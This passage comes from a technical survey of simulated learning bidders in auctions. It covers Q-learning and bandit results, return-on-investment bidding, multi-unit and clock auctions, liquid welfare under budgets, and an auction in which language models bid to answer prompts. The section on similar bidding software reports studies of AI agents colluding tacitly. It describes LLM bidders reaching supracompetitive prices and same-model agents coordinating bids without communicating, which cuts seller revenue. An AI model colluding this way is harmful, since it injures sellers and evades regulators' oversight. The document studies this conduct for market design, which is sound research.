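Bichler and colleagues then gave three bidders new values in every round, drawn uniformly from 21 levels between 0 and 1. Each bidder had a separate learner for each value and chose from 21 possible bids. The reserve price was 0.05. They ran every combination ten times, for ten million rounds each time, and measured revenue over the last 40,000 rounds. For comparison, they computed the equilibrium with SODA, an algorithm that adjusts all the bidders' strategies by gradient steps. The table includes results for bidders who maximise return on investment, an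 objective explained below.

| Learner | Profit, first-price | Profit, second-price | Return on investment, first-price | Return on investment, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed equilibrium | 0.496 | 0.497 | 0.344 | 0.502 |
| Exp3 | 0.497 | 0.496 | 0.350 | 0.486 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.494 | 0.497 | 0.349 | 0.489 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.509 | 0.496 | 0.355 | 0.499 |
| Q-learning | 0.506 | 0.499 | 0.406 | 0.492 |

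When bidders maximised profit, all four algorithms produced revenue within 3% of the equilibrium level. Even Q-learning with Banchio and Skrzypacz's parameters did not produce low prices. If the bidders had colluded by halving their equilibrium bids, revenue would have been about 0.25.

Bichler and colleagues also computed how much a bidder could gain by switching to its best reply. In the first-price auction, the gain was 0.3% of its profit with Thompson sampling, 2.1% with Q-learning and 2.5% with Exp3. It was 13% with epsilon-greedy, which never stops making random bids. With bids at half the equilibrium level, the gain would have been 20%. The calculation treats the bidders' strategies as independent, so it could miss coordination between them. The revenue figures come from actual rounds, so they would reflect any large fall in price.

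Rawat's simulations with random values were less favourable to first-price auctions. Each bidder sees a private signal, and its value may also depend partly on the other bidders' signals. With Q-learning, final revenue averaged 0.432 in first-price auctions and 0.486 in second-price auctions. With uniform signals and continuous bids, equilibrium revenue would average about 0.44 in both formats over the same combinations of settings. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from bidding above equilibrium in second-price auctions rather than below it in first-price auctions.

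Rawat also tested two algorithms that fit a linear model of each bid's profit, using the signal as an input. With LinUCB, which favours bids with uncertain profits, first-price revenue was about 0.10 lower than second-price revenue. The difference was about 0.05 with a version of Thompson sampling. These runs lasted 100,000 rounds, a hundredth as many as in Bichler and colleagues' runs. Rawat uses the term "bid suppression" and does not claim that the bidders coordinated.

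### Bidders who maximise return on investment

Advertisers often give a specialist firm a fixed budget and judge it by return on investment. A bidder with value v who wins at price p gets a return of (v − p)/p, and a losing bidder gets zero. With a value of 0.8, paying 0.2 instead of 0.4 raises profit from 0.4 to 0.6 but triples the return from 1 to 3. Bidders who maximize return therefore shade their bids more in a first-price auction than those who maximize profit. In a second-price auction, bidding their true value is still optimal.

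Bichler and colleagues derive the first-price equilibrium for n bidders with independent uniform values and a reserve price r:

$$\beta(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{v}{1+\ln(v/r)} & n=2,\\[2ex]\dfrac{(n-2)\,v^{n-1}}{(n-1)\,v^{n-2}-r^{n-2}} & n>2.\end{cases}$$

With two bidders and a reserve of 0.05, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.21, while a profit maximiser would bid 0.40. Integrating over both values gives revenue of about 0.18, which is about 45% lower than the 0.34 in the second-price auction. The bidders are nevertheless in equilibrium, and the item still goes to the one with the higher value.

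The gap closes quickly as competition increases. For three or more bidders and a negligible reserve, the formula implies that first-price revenue is lower by a fraction

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2},$$

which is 25% for three bidders, 6% for five and 1% for ten.

With three bidders, the computed equilibrium also had a large revenue gap between the formats. First-price revenue was 0.344, 31% below second-price revenue. The coarse grid exaggerates the gap, since the formula for continuous bids gives first-price revenue of about 0.39 at the same reserve. Exp3 and Thompson sampling came close to the computed revenue in both formats. With Q-learning, first-price revenue was higher than in equilibrium because the bidders had not learned to shade their bids enough. They could have gained 14% by switching to their best reply.

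Revenue still differs between the two auctions when one of two bidders maximises return on investment and the other maximises profit. It could then be 30% lower in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction. Bichler and colleagues also studied a third goal, return on spend (v/p) with a penalty for payments close to a per-auction budget. With three bidders pursuing this goal, equilibrium revenue was 0.544 in the first-price auction and 0.555 in the second-price auction.

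Some ad exchanges reported losing revenue after they switched to first-price auctions. Bichler and colleagues argue that the bidders' goals could explain the loss without collusion. Real bidders keep their goals and algorithms confidential, so the simulations cannot show which explanation is right.

### Simulations and the no-regret theory

These results do not contradict the theorem that no-regret bidders can pool at low prices, because the results and the theorem cover different cases.

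| Work | Learners | Values | First-price outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Skrzypacz | Identical Q-learners | Fixed at 1 | Far below equilibrium unless bidders get extra feedback |
| Bichler and colleagues | Q-learning and four bandit algorithms | Fixed at 1 | Mostly equilibrium, with exceptions |
| Bichler and colleagues | Exp3, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy, Q-learning | Random, uniform | Close to equilibrium |
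| *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* | Any learners without regret at each value | Random, independent | Can be far below equilibrium for some distributions |
| Zhang | Any learners without regret against a single bid | Random, the same for all bidders | Can be far below equilibrium |

Bichler and colleagues tested their bandit learners only on uniform values, a favourable case because the numerical results for two bidders suggest that uniform values allow little pooling. They studied a bell-shaped distribution only by computing equilibria with SODA. Their simulations therefore do not show how bandit learners bid when values follow the distributions for which theory allows large losses.

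The learning rule may still prevent pooling in such cases. In the earlier example, two bidders with values of 1 or 1.2 make identical random bids and cut revenue almost in half. Against such a rival, a bidder with value 1.2 would earn 0.32 on average from a fixed bid between 0.80 and 0.88, but at most 0.29 from one below 0.75. A mean-based learner with that value would therefore rarely bid below 0.75, whereas 64% of the bids at that value in the example do. Exponential weights and Exp3 are both mean-based, so if they converge, they must converge to a different outcome. This calculation does not rule out every other low-revenue equilibrium.

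Learners that avoid swap regret offer another safeguard. Ipsen and Skoulakis proved their revenue guarantee for known values and also ran experiments with values drawn independently from one distribution. In these experiments, revenue approached the expected second-highest value, as in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Extending the proof to random values remains an open problem.

The two approaches also rank the formats differently. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners pay more in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions. Zhang compares the standard formats by the lowest revenue that no-regret bidders could produce, and this minimum is highest in the first-price auction. A seller who expects Q-learning bidders may therefore choose a different format than a seller who wants protection against every no-regret rule.

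### Similar bidding software and language models

Bichler and colleagues found low bids most often when they paired identical Q-learners, and newer work also suggests that similarity between bidders matters. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for automated ad bidding, includes two kinds of bidder built on the same type of neural network, which tended to bid alike and settle at low prices. One of the two outscored a rival design only when the other was also in the market, and *PlatformBid* interprets this as a sign that the advantage came from the low prices. To counter this, the benchmark sets price floors at 80% of past market prices.

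*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) studies reinforcement-learning bidders in simulated power markets. The bidders sustained profits above the competitive level, particularly when transmission limits were binding. One test checked whether these profits would last by starting from the learned bids and letting the bidders repeatedly switch to their best replies. The outcomes met several independent criteria for tacit collusion, but the paper treats them as a warning rather than conclusive evidence.

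Language models can bid without a long training run. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) mainly studies sellers that set prices, but it also places language-model bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction. Two bidders value the item equally, at 1, 3.2 or 10. After each round, they learn whether they won and the lowest bid that would have won. This information led Q-learners to compete, but a language model can use it in other ways, such as to detect and respond to a rival's higher bid. In the pricing experiments, the models reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes to their instructions substantially altered the result.

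Bidders can also reduce revenue without lowering their average bids. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers two firms whose bidding agents use the same language model and never communicate. Their choices may still coincide, and the seller then receives less than it would from two independent bidders. In the earlier example with four pairs of bids, matching bids lowered first-price revenue from 0.61 to 0.46. A regulator who looked at each bidder's bids separately would see no difference. In a second-price auction, matching bids would instead raise revenue from 0.31 to 0.46, because the lower of the two bids sets the price.

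The paper reproduces the effect with real language models. It also cites pricing research in which algorithms raised prices by about 22%, but by only 7% to 10% when the agents differed. More randomness in the models' answers weakened the link between their bids in every model family, though the trend was not statistically significant across the five settings tested.

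## Simulations of multi-unit, multi-stage and budget-limited auctions

When a single item is sold to bidders with uniformly distributed values, researchers can compare simulated bids with a known equilibrium. Theorists know far fewer equilibria for auctions that sell several units, run in stages or involve bidders with budgets. Simulations are most useful in these cases, but their results are harder to check.

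### Pay-as-bid auctions for several units

Some governments sell bonds in pay-as-bid auctions. If M identical units are for sale, the M highest bids win, and each winner pays what it bid for each unit it wins. In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions*, Galgana and Golrezaei (2023) note that economists have found the equilibrium only in special cases, such as auctions of two units.

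A bidder submits a list of bids, one per unit, in descending order. With 20 possible bids, there are 42,504 such lists for five units and about 69 billion for 20 units, so a learner cannot keep a separate weight for each list. Galgana and Golrezaei solve this by splitting the payoff by unit. Let $r_m$ be the m-th lowest of the M highest rival bids. A bidder wins at least m units if its m-th bid beats $r_m$, so apart from ties its payoff is

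$$u(\mathbf b)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}(v_m-b_m)\,\mathbf 1[b_m>r_m],$$

where $v_m$ is the value of the m-th unit. Suppose two units are for sale and the two highest rival bids are 0.3 and 0.6. A bidder who bids 0.5 and 0.4 wins one unit, because 0.5 beats 0.3 but 0.4 doesn't beat 0.6. The payoff from each bid depends only on that bid, and the only link between them is that the second cannot exceed the first.

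The learner therefore needs only one running total $W_m(b)$ for each unit m and bid b, which makes 100 totals for five units and 400 for 20. Starting from the last unit, it computes

$$S_m(b)=e^{\eta W_m(b)}\sum_{b'\le b}S_{m+1}(b'),$$

with the sum set to 1 for the last unit. It then draws the first bid with probability proportional to $S_1$, the second with probability proportional to $S_2$ among bids no higher than the first, and so on. Every list has the same probability as it would if exponential weights tracked all the lists separately. A similar recursion finds the best fixed list for all past rounds, so a researcher can measure regret exactly without searching billions of lists.

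Galgana and Golrezaei simulated three bidders competing for five units, with 20 possible bids and no overbidding. They drew values uniformly between 0 and 1 and kept them fixed throughout a run. Bidders with full feedback used the method above for 10,000 rounds, while those with bandit feedback used a related algorithm for 100,000.

In both cases, the winning bids and the highest losing bid converged to nearly the same value. A winner who bids well above the highest losing bid can bid less and still keep the unit, so differences between winning bids tend to disappear. This weakens a common objection to pay-as-bid auctions, that winners pay different prices for the same good. But fixed values make the final price easy to learn. If demand changed from one auction to the next, winners might still pay different prices.

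The study also simulated uniform-price auctions, in which every winner pays the lowest winning bid. The table shows results with bandit feedback, as shares of the best possible welfare.

| | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| Mean welfare | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| Lowest welfare | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Mean revenue | 0.626 | 0.481 |
| Lowest revenue | 0.39 | 0.08 |

The pay-as-bid auction earned 30% more revenue and lost slightly more welfare. The gap was smaller with full feedback. In the uniform-price auction, bidders kept bidding more for their first units than for later ones, since a high bid costs nothing extra unless it sets the price. The uniform-price learner also tracks pairs of consecutive bids, which requires many more weights, so the auction's lower revenue may partly reflect slower learning.

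Revenue was low in both formats. If each unit sold for the highest value left unserved, revenue would be about 77% of the best possible welfare. The coarse bid grid may explain part of the shortfall. In one simulated market, the five highest values are 0.89, 0.89, 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64. The sixth, 0.55, belongs to a bidder who would win two units in the efficient allocation. If all winning bids are 0.40, that bidder can secure a third unit by raising three bids to 0.45. It would gain 0.10 on the third unit but pay 0.05 more for each of the other two, so it gains nothing overall. Revenue at a price of 0.40 is 53% of the best possible welfare, against 73% at 0.55. On a finer grid, the bidder could outbid its rivals by a smaller amount, and the price could rise further.

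Incomplete learning is another possible reason. Galgana and Golrezaei report that in several runs some bidders never found their best bids and ended with large regret. Those runs do not approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), so the averages in the table combine equilibrium outcomes with outcomes from runs where some bidders failed to learn. With 12 or 48 bidders, bids settled faster and revenue was higher.

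### Clock auctions with a cost for staying in

In a clock auction, the seller raises the price each round and bidders decide whether to stay in. Nelson and colleagues study a version in which bidders must pay each time they stay, for example in blockchain transaction fees. The seller can promise to reimburse this cost in some rounds, and wants to know which rounds are worth reimbursing.

In the main example, each of two bidders has a private signal, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The item is worth the sum of the two signals to both bidders. Bidders choose whether to stay at prices of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and each decision to stay costs 0.1. A bidder who stays alone wins at the current price. If both leave together, or both stay until the price reaches 2, a random draw picks the buyer.

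In the predicted equilibrium, a bidder with signal 0 leaves at once and a bidder with signal 1 stays. If both stay, they learn that the item is worth 2. Their later choices follow by working backwards. Suppose the price is 1.5, the seller reimburses nothing and the rival stays with probability s. The two options then earn

$$\text{leave: }\;0.25\,(1-s),\qquad\text{stay: }\;0.5\,(1-s)-0.1 .$$

They are equal at s = 0.6, so each bidder stays with that probability. The same calculation at earlier prices gives the first row of the table.

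| Decisions reimbursed | Probability of staying at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | Revenue after reimbursements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87, 1, 0.60 | 0.125 |
| All but the first | 1, 1, 1 | 0.126 |
| All | 1, 1, 1 | 0.066 |
| Last only | 1, 0.80, 1 | 0.136 |

Of these four rules, reimbursing only the last decision earns the seller the most. Some auctions end earlier than under full reimbursement, but the seller saves more in payments than it loses on the sale price. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for two bidders and low costs, this rule is the best among those that pay both bidders equally in each round, if bidders play the symmetric equilibrium described above.

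Their learners use counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps running regrets for individual actions rather than complete strategies. Each situation, defined by a bidder's signal and the history so far, has one regret for staying and another for leaving. The bidder chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. If the regrets are 3 for staying and 1 for leaving, the bidder stays 75% of the time. After two million iterations, the researchers average the strategies used during training and test the averaged strategy.

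### Checking learned play against solved cases

No theorem guarantees that the averaged strategies form a Nash equilibrium in auctions like these, so Nelson and colleagues tested them for profitable deviations. All 150 sets passed, and 141 also matched the theoretical probabilities of staying, which the learners never saw. The other nine all came from four-bidder auctions without reimbursement, and even there revenue was within 0.0011 of theory.

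The deviation test and the comparison with a solved case catch different errors. If a program breaks ties by the wrong rule, learners could reach an equilibrium of the wrong auction and still pass the deviation test, but the comparison could reveal the mistake. The comparison also shows which equilibrium the learners reach when the auction has several, and how far revenue can differ from theory when no bidder has much to gain by deviating.

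This test is harder than the two-bidder check by Elzayn and colleagues, where each bidder had a bid that was best whatever the rival did. Here the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to stay. With two bidders, reimbursing only the last decision earned the most of the four rules in all 15 combinations of cost and random seed. Its average advantage over no reimbursement was within 1% of the theoretical value.

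After these checks, Nelson and colleagues used the method on a four-bidder auction that theory does not solve, with a higher cost of about 0.307 and price steps of 1. The best of the 625 reimbursement schedules they tried paid half the cost at a price of 1, a quarter at a price of 2 and nothing at other prices. It earned 0.490, compared with 0.472 for no reimbursement. Reimbursing only the last decision, which was the best rule for two bidders, also earned 0.472, so it had almost no benefit here.

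The gain of 0.018 is well above the revenue errors in the solved cases. But those cases had costs of at most 0.1 and used 20 times as many training iterations, so they support the four-bidder result only indirectly. The runner-up schedule was only 0.0001 behind, so the simulations do not establish which is better.

### Proportional-share auctions

A proportional-share auction, also called the Kelly mechanism, sells a divisible resource such as network bandwidth. Each bidder pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids, so bids of 30 and 10 buy 75% and 25% of the resource. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) simulates bidders whose value rises with the logarithm of their share. This auction has a single Nash equilibrium.

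When all bidders used the same learning rule, they usually reached the equilibrium. Ten identical bidders reached it in 7 rounds when each replied optimally to the previous round's bids. Gradient descent, which moves each bid in the direction that would have raised profit, took 240 rounds with a fixed learning rate. Dual averaging, which uses the sum of all past gradients, took 311.

Mixing learning rules could prevent convergence. When 90% of bidders replied optimally to the last round and the rest used gradient descent or dual averaging, the minority's bids kept oscillating. With other mixtures, bids settled away from the equilibrium. Average payoffs still stayed between 0.64 and 0.67, compared with about 0.655 in equilibrium.

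These differences are larger than they look, because Ben Mazziane and colleagues scale payoffs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. The logarithm of a tiny share is very low, so the scale covers a wide range and makes differences look small. In the simulation's own units, the payoffs differ from equilibrium by up to about 11, roughly an eighth of the equilibrium bid of 90.

### Welfare when bidders have budgets

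Ordinary welfare is a poor measure when bidders cannot pay what an item is worth to them. Suppose bidder A values an item at 100 in every round but can spend only 1 per round on average, while bidder B values it at 10 and can pay that much. If B bids 10, A can afford to win only one round in ten. Average welfare is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, compared with 100 if A always won. The ratio of 0.19 reflects A's lack of money more than any fault in the auction.

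Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which caps each bidder's value at its budget. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, apply the cap to average value:

$$\text{liquid welfare}=\sum_i\min\{\mathbb E[\text{value won by }i],\,B_i\},$$

where $B_i$ is bidder i's average budget per round. This is the most that the bidders could pay in total for what they receive. In the example, A contributes 1 and B contributes 9, for a total of 10. The best possible liquid welfare is 10.9, which requires A to win one round in 100 and B to win the rest. The liquid welfare ratio is therefore about 0.92.

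Budgets can also create inefficient equilibria. Suppose B's value is 1 instead of 10 and both bidders always bid 1, with ties going to A. A wins every round and spends its whole budget. A would lose if it bid less, and B could not profit by bidding more, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Liquid welfare is 1, because A's contribution is capped at its budget. If A won one round in 100 and B won the rest, liquid welfare would be 1.99, so the ratio of equilibrium welfare to this alternative is about 0.50. Without budgets, every Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction with known values is efficient.

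### Regret when some bids are unaffordable

A bidder with a budget should not regret passing up a bid it could not have afforded. Kroll and colleagues therefore define a CCE by considering only deviations whose average cost stays within the budget. Whether a bidder can afford a deviation depends on its rivals' bids, which determine how often the deviation wins and, in some formats, how much the bidder pays.

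Suppose a bidder in a repeated first-price auction has a value of 1 and an average budget of 0.2 per round, and its rival bids 0.3 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the others. A bid just above 0.6 would always win and earn 0.4 per round, but would cost 0.6. A bid just above 0.3 would win half the time, earning an average of 0.35 and costing 0.15. Always bidding this lower amount would give the bidder a regret of 0.05 per round under the usual definition.

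The bidder could afford to make the higher bid in one round out of nine, which would bring its average cost to exactly 0.2. Its average profit would be about 0.356, so its regret against affordable alternatives is only about 0.006. A regret check for a bidder with a budget has to include random mixtures of bids, because a mixture can earn more than any affordable fixed bid. This isn't necessary without a budget, since a mixture never earns more than the best bid in it. The program must record what every alternative bid would have cost as well as what it would have earned.

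This definition requires only that average spending stay within the budget. Real advertising budgets can run out partway through a campaign, after which the advertiser cannot bid. Overspending in early rounds therefore limits later bids, and comparing average payments does not capture this.

### How much efficiency budgets can cost

Kroll and colleagues prove that in first-price auctions with budgets, the best possible liquid welfare can be up to about 2.188 times that of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), compared with 1.582 times without budgets. Budgets therefore lower the price of anarchy, expressed as the worst-case ratio of equilibrium to optimal liquid welfare, from 0.63 to 0.46. Both bounds are exact, even for a single item.

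The proof adapts the smoothness argument. A bidder whose winnings are worth at least its budget contributes as much liquid welfare as it can. Any other bidder could have switched to the random bid from the smoothness proof. If that bid would cost too much, the bidder could make it in only some rounds and sit out the rest. The guarantee is lower than without budgets because bidders at their caps can still keep others from winning, as A does in the example above.

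The table shows the price of anarchy for CCE in several formats. The guarantees for the last three formats assume that bidders do not overbid on average. In the multi-unit formats, each bidder names one price and a quantity.

| Format | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, one or more items | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Pay-as-bid, several identical units | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Uniform price, several identical units | 0.46 | 0.46 |
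| Second-price, several items | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Generalized second-price (GSP), ad slots | 0.43 | 0.39 |

For a first-price simulation with budgets, 0.46 therefore replaces 0.63 as the lowest ratio to expect when the bidders have almost no affordable regret.

### Automated bidders with return targets

Many advertisers give an automated bidder a return target as well as a budget. The bidder tries to win as much value as possible while keeping total value to at least a set multiple of total spending. The return-on-investment maximisers that Bichler and colleagues simulated instead try to make the return itself as high as possible. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends liquid welfare to bidders with budgets and return targets by counting only what they would be willing to pay. If an advertiser wants at least 2 in value for every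 1 spent, at most half the value counts, because the advertiser would pay no more than that.

Automated bidders often use pacing, in which they multiply all their values by the same number to get their bids. They raise this multiplier when they can spend more and lower it when they are spending too much. In second-price auctions, pacing can waste up to half of the possible liquid welfare. Suppose A values one ad slot at 1 and another at 0.01, B values only the second slot, at 1, and neither may spend more than the value it receives. If A bids slightly more than 100 times its values and B bids its values, A wins the first slot for free and the second for 1. The total value is then 1.01, compared with 2 if B had won the second slot.

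If A's multiplier is 110, it bids 110 for the first slot and 1.1 for the second. It wins the first for free because B does not want it. B bids 1 for the second slot and loses, so A pays 1 for a slot it values at 0.01. A still meets its target because it receives 1.01 in value and spends 1. B cannot win the second slot without paying 1.1 for a value of 1. Total welfare is 1.01, although it could be 2.

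No equilibrium of this kind can have a ratio below one half. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) report in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that the same guarantee holds when bidders adjust their multipliers by certain gradient methods, even if the multipliers never settle. For first-price auctions, however, Kroll and colleagues cite work showing that the possible loss grows with the number of bidders when value-maximising bidders have budgets and each use a single multiplier.

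A platform that wants to steer its automated bidders towards a better equilibrium may face a hard computational problem. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in second-price auctions, it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose welfare is more than slightly above half that of the best equilibrium. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium achieves noticeably more than half the best possible welfare. In the auctions used for the proof, finding an equilibrium can be easy, so the difficulty is in finding a good one.

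The hardness partly extends to learning bidders. Anagnostides and colleagues consider sequences of multipliers in which a bidder that keeps building up unspent surplus must eventually raise its multiplier. Finding such a sequence with more than about 82% of the best one's welfare is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, so simulations may still find good outcomes in particular markets. But unless P = NP, no fast learning procedure can reliably find a near-optimal outcome in every market, whatever its starting multipliers and learning rates.

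## Solving for typical and worst equilibria directly

A researcher can also compute an approximate equilibrium directly, without simulating how bidders learn, and can steer the computation towards equilibria with low welfare. Trivedi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, did both for markets in which AI models bid to answer users' prompts. In the largest market, the first-price auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare at an ordinary equilibrium and 98.8% at one selected for low welfare.

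### Values from test results

Each prompt is a separate auction. The winning model pays its bid, answers the prompt and collects a reward for the quality of its answer. Its value for the prompt is the expected reward minus the cost of running the model.

The values come from EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, question answering and reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues dropped two models whose size they could not determine. For each prompt, they found the 16 most similar prompts and estimated each model's chance of success as the share of these it had answered correctly. They then subtracted the model's cost, which they set to its number of parameters in trillions. For example, a model with 7.7 billion parameters that got 12 of the 16 prompts right has a value of 0.75 − 0.0077 ≈ 0.742.

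They then sorted the prompts into 20 clusters by similarity. A bidder knows the prompt's cluster and its own value, but only the distribution of its rivals' values across the prompts in that cluster. The program treats each prompt as one joint draw of all 110 values, which preserves the correlation between models that tend to succeed on the same prompts.

### Fictitious play

The solver is a form of fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player repeatedly plays the best reply to the average of the others' past actions. *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (Heymann and Mertikopoulos, 2026) tested it on first-price auctions with correlated values. The program keeps a probability for every bid at every possible value, and in each round it shifts some probability to the current best reply.

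Heymann and Mertikopoulos tested fictitious play in a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. In equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 draws its bid between 0 and 1/2 from the distribution F(b) = b/(1 − b), and every bid in that range has an expected payoff of 1/2. Fictitious play came close to this equilibrium on a grid of bids, but only when neither bidder got the item in a tie. In 20 random auctions with correlated values, no bidder could gain much by deviating from the final strategies. Heymann and Mertikopoulos do not claim that the method converges in every first-price auction, and it is known not to converge in some other games.

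Trivedi and colleagues use a coarser version. They divide each model's values within a cluster into five groups of equal size and give each group one shading factor. A factor of 0.8 means bidding 80% of one's value. The full market has 110 × 5 × 20 = 11,000 factors.

All bidders start by bidding their values. The program then goes through the bidders in turn and computes the average profit from factors of 0, 0.01, 0.02, up to 1, plus any that would just beat the highest rival bid on some prompt. After the first round, it moves each bid a quarter of the way to the best reply. For example, if a model with value 0.6 bids 0.48 and its best factor is 0.7, its best reply is 0.42 and its new bid is 0.465. The program stops when no bid has moved by more than 0.001 for ten rounds in a row, or after 100 rounds.

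This procedure averages bids, whereas Heymann and Mertikopoulos average probabilities. If a bidder's best reply kept switching between 0 and 0.5, this procedure would make the bidder bid somewhere in between instead of randomising. Heymann and Mertikopoulos's evidence of convergence therefore supports the coarser solver only indirectly.

### Choosing a bad equilibrium on purpose

Trivedi and colleagues solved every market twice, once with a typical solver and once with an adversarial one. The typical solver always picks the most profitable factor. The adversarial solver picks the factor that leads to the lowest welfare among those that earn a positive profit of at least 95% of the maximum.

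Suppose a bidder would earn 0.100 with a factor of 0.80, 0.097 with 0.74 and 0.090 with 0.65. The typical solver picks 0.80. The adversarial solver can pick 0.74 but not 0.65, and it picks 0.74 if the lower bids would lose more prompts to rivals that value them less.

The table shows the results for all 110 models, beside three simple rules for assigning prompts without an auction.

| Rule | Share of best possible welfare | Share in the rule's worst cluster |
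|---|---|---|
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| Best single model for all prompts | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

The auction does better than the fixed rules because bids reflect each bidder's value for the individual prompt, while the best fixed rule uses only the cluster. A central router with the same 110 estimates could pick the highest one and reach 100%. The auction removes the need to collect those estimates, and judging by the table, bid shading seems to waste little of the benefit from the extra information. Welfare here is based on estimated accuracy, not on whether the chosen model answered the prompt correctly.

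### The competitive-floor guarantee

The solver's results apply only to the equilibria it found, while the guarantees for markets with strong rivals cover every Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which no bidder overbids. These guarantees depend on what Trivedi and colleagues call a competitive floor, a value that two or more bidders reliably reach.

The guarantee of 0.82 given earlier is for a market where the highest value averages 1 and at least two bidders always have values of 0.5 or more. In equilibrium, the winning bid is never below 0.5. If it were, at least one of two bidders willing to pay more would gain by raising its lowest bids slightly, since both could not be winning. Since nobody overbids, the winner's value is also at least 0.5, which guarantees 0.5 of welfare. The random-bid argument from the smoothness proof, with bids starting at 0.5 instead of 0, adds 1 − 1/e of the remaining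 0.5, or about 0.32.

Real markets sometimes lack a second strong bidder. If at least m bidders reach a share α of the expected highest value, except with probability ε, the guarantee becomes

$$1-\frac1e+\alpha\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac1e-\bigl[\varepsilon^{m-1}\bigl(m-(m-1)\varepsilon\bigr)\bigr]^{1/m}\right\}.$$

With three bidders, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the term in square brackets, raised to the power 1/3, is about 0.19 and the guarantee is 0.77. If the floor never failed, the guarantee would be 0.93. Failures in one auction out of 20 lower it this much because bidders cannot tell exactly when competition will be missing, so they may shade their bids in other auctions too.

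A researcher can try every α and m, read the failure rate ε from the data and keep the highest guarantee. The result is 79.9% for the full market and 67.6% for the worst cluster. The guarantee uses no information about the market except the floor, which helps explain why it is so far below the solver's results.

Efficiency may also be helped by the models' values being nearly independent once the prompt is known. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the 1 − 1/e² guarantee for independent values then holds approximately. On average, a prediction from the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5 percentage points. They constructed the values in a way that favours this result, because every model's value for a prompt is an average over the same 16 neighbours.

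### One strong model against weak rivals

To see when auctions lose more welfare, Trivedi and colleagues picked four groups of four models, with nearly the same best possible welfare in each group. The last column shows the losses in adversarial equilibria.

| Models | Gap between highest and second-highest value | Winner's average shading | Largest loss the guarantee allows | Loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
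| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
| Four diverse generalists | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| One generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

Welfare is lost when a strong model shades its bid more than its rivals do. For example, it might value a prompt at 0.6 but bid 0.36, and lose to a rival that values the prompt at 0.4 and bids 0.38. If every model shaded equally, say by bidding 80% of its value, the one with the highest value would still win and no welfare would be lost. Replacing one niche model with a second generalist reduced the loss from 5.1% to 0.8%.

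Random markets of 2 to 25 models followed the same pattern. Trivedi and colleagues grouped them by their guarantee and drew 100,000 markets for each group. The lowest 0.1% of markets had welfare ratios of 0.82 or less at adversarial equilibria when the guarantee was barely above 0.63, and 0.96 or less when it was at least 0.90. A platform can therefore use the guarantee to identify risky markets without solving for any equilibrium.

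A platform can also add competition by entering a model of its own that bids its publicly announced value. In markets with the strongest model and five random rivals, this raised the lowest 0.1% of adversarial ratios from 0.94 to 0.96 when the platform's model came from the upper half of the ranking. Excluding weak models before the auction also helped slightly, until the filter began removing models that were best on some prompts.

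### What the adversarial search can establish

An adversarial run, like a low-regret simulation, can prove only that an approximate equilibrium exists with the welfare ratio it found. The solver changes one bidder at a time, so it can miss equilibria that require several bidders to change together. It also starts from truthful bids and mostly lowers them, which Trivedi and colleagues note may keep it from reaching some equilibria.

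The adversarial solver clearly failed to find the worst case in some runs. In the experiment on excluding weak models, it ended with higher welfare than the typical solver in up to 9% of markets. Trivedi and colleagues took this as a sign that the bids had not settled and dropped those markets. For the full market, the theorem rules out an exact equilibrium below 79.9%, but there could still be one between 79.9% and 98.8% that the search missed.

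The error can also go the other way, because a solver that lets bidders give up to 5% of their profit can return an outcome worse than every exact equilibrium. The smoothness argument limits this effect. If each bidder earns at least 95% of what it could earn from any alternative, the general guarantee falls only from 0.63 to 0.60.

Simulated learners approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). The solver instead approximates a Bayes-Nash equilibrium because it assumes that bidders choose their strategies independently, so it cannot find low-revenue outcomes like the one with four pairs of identical bids. The linear program for the worst CCE would cover those outcomes, but it is far too large to solve for 110 bidders.

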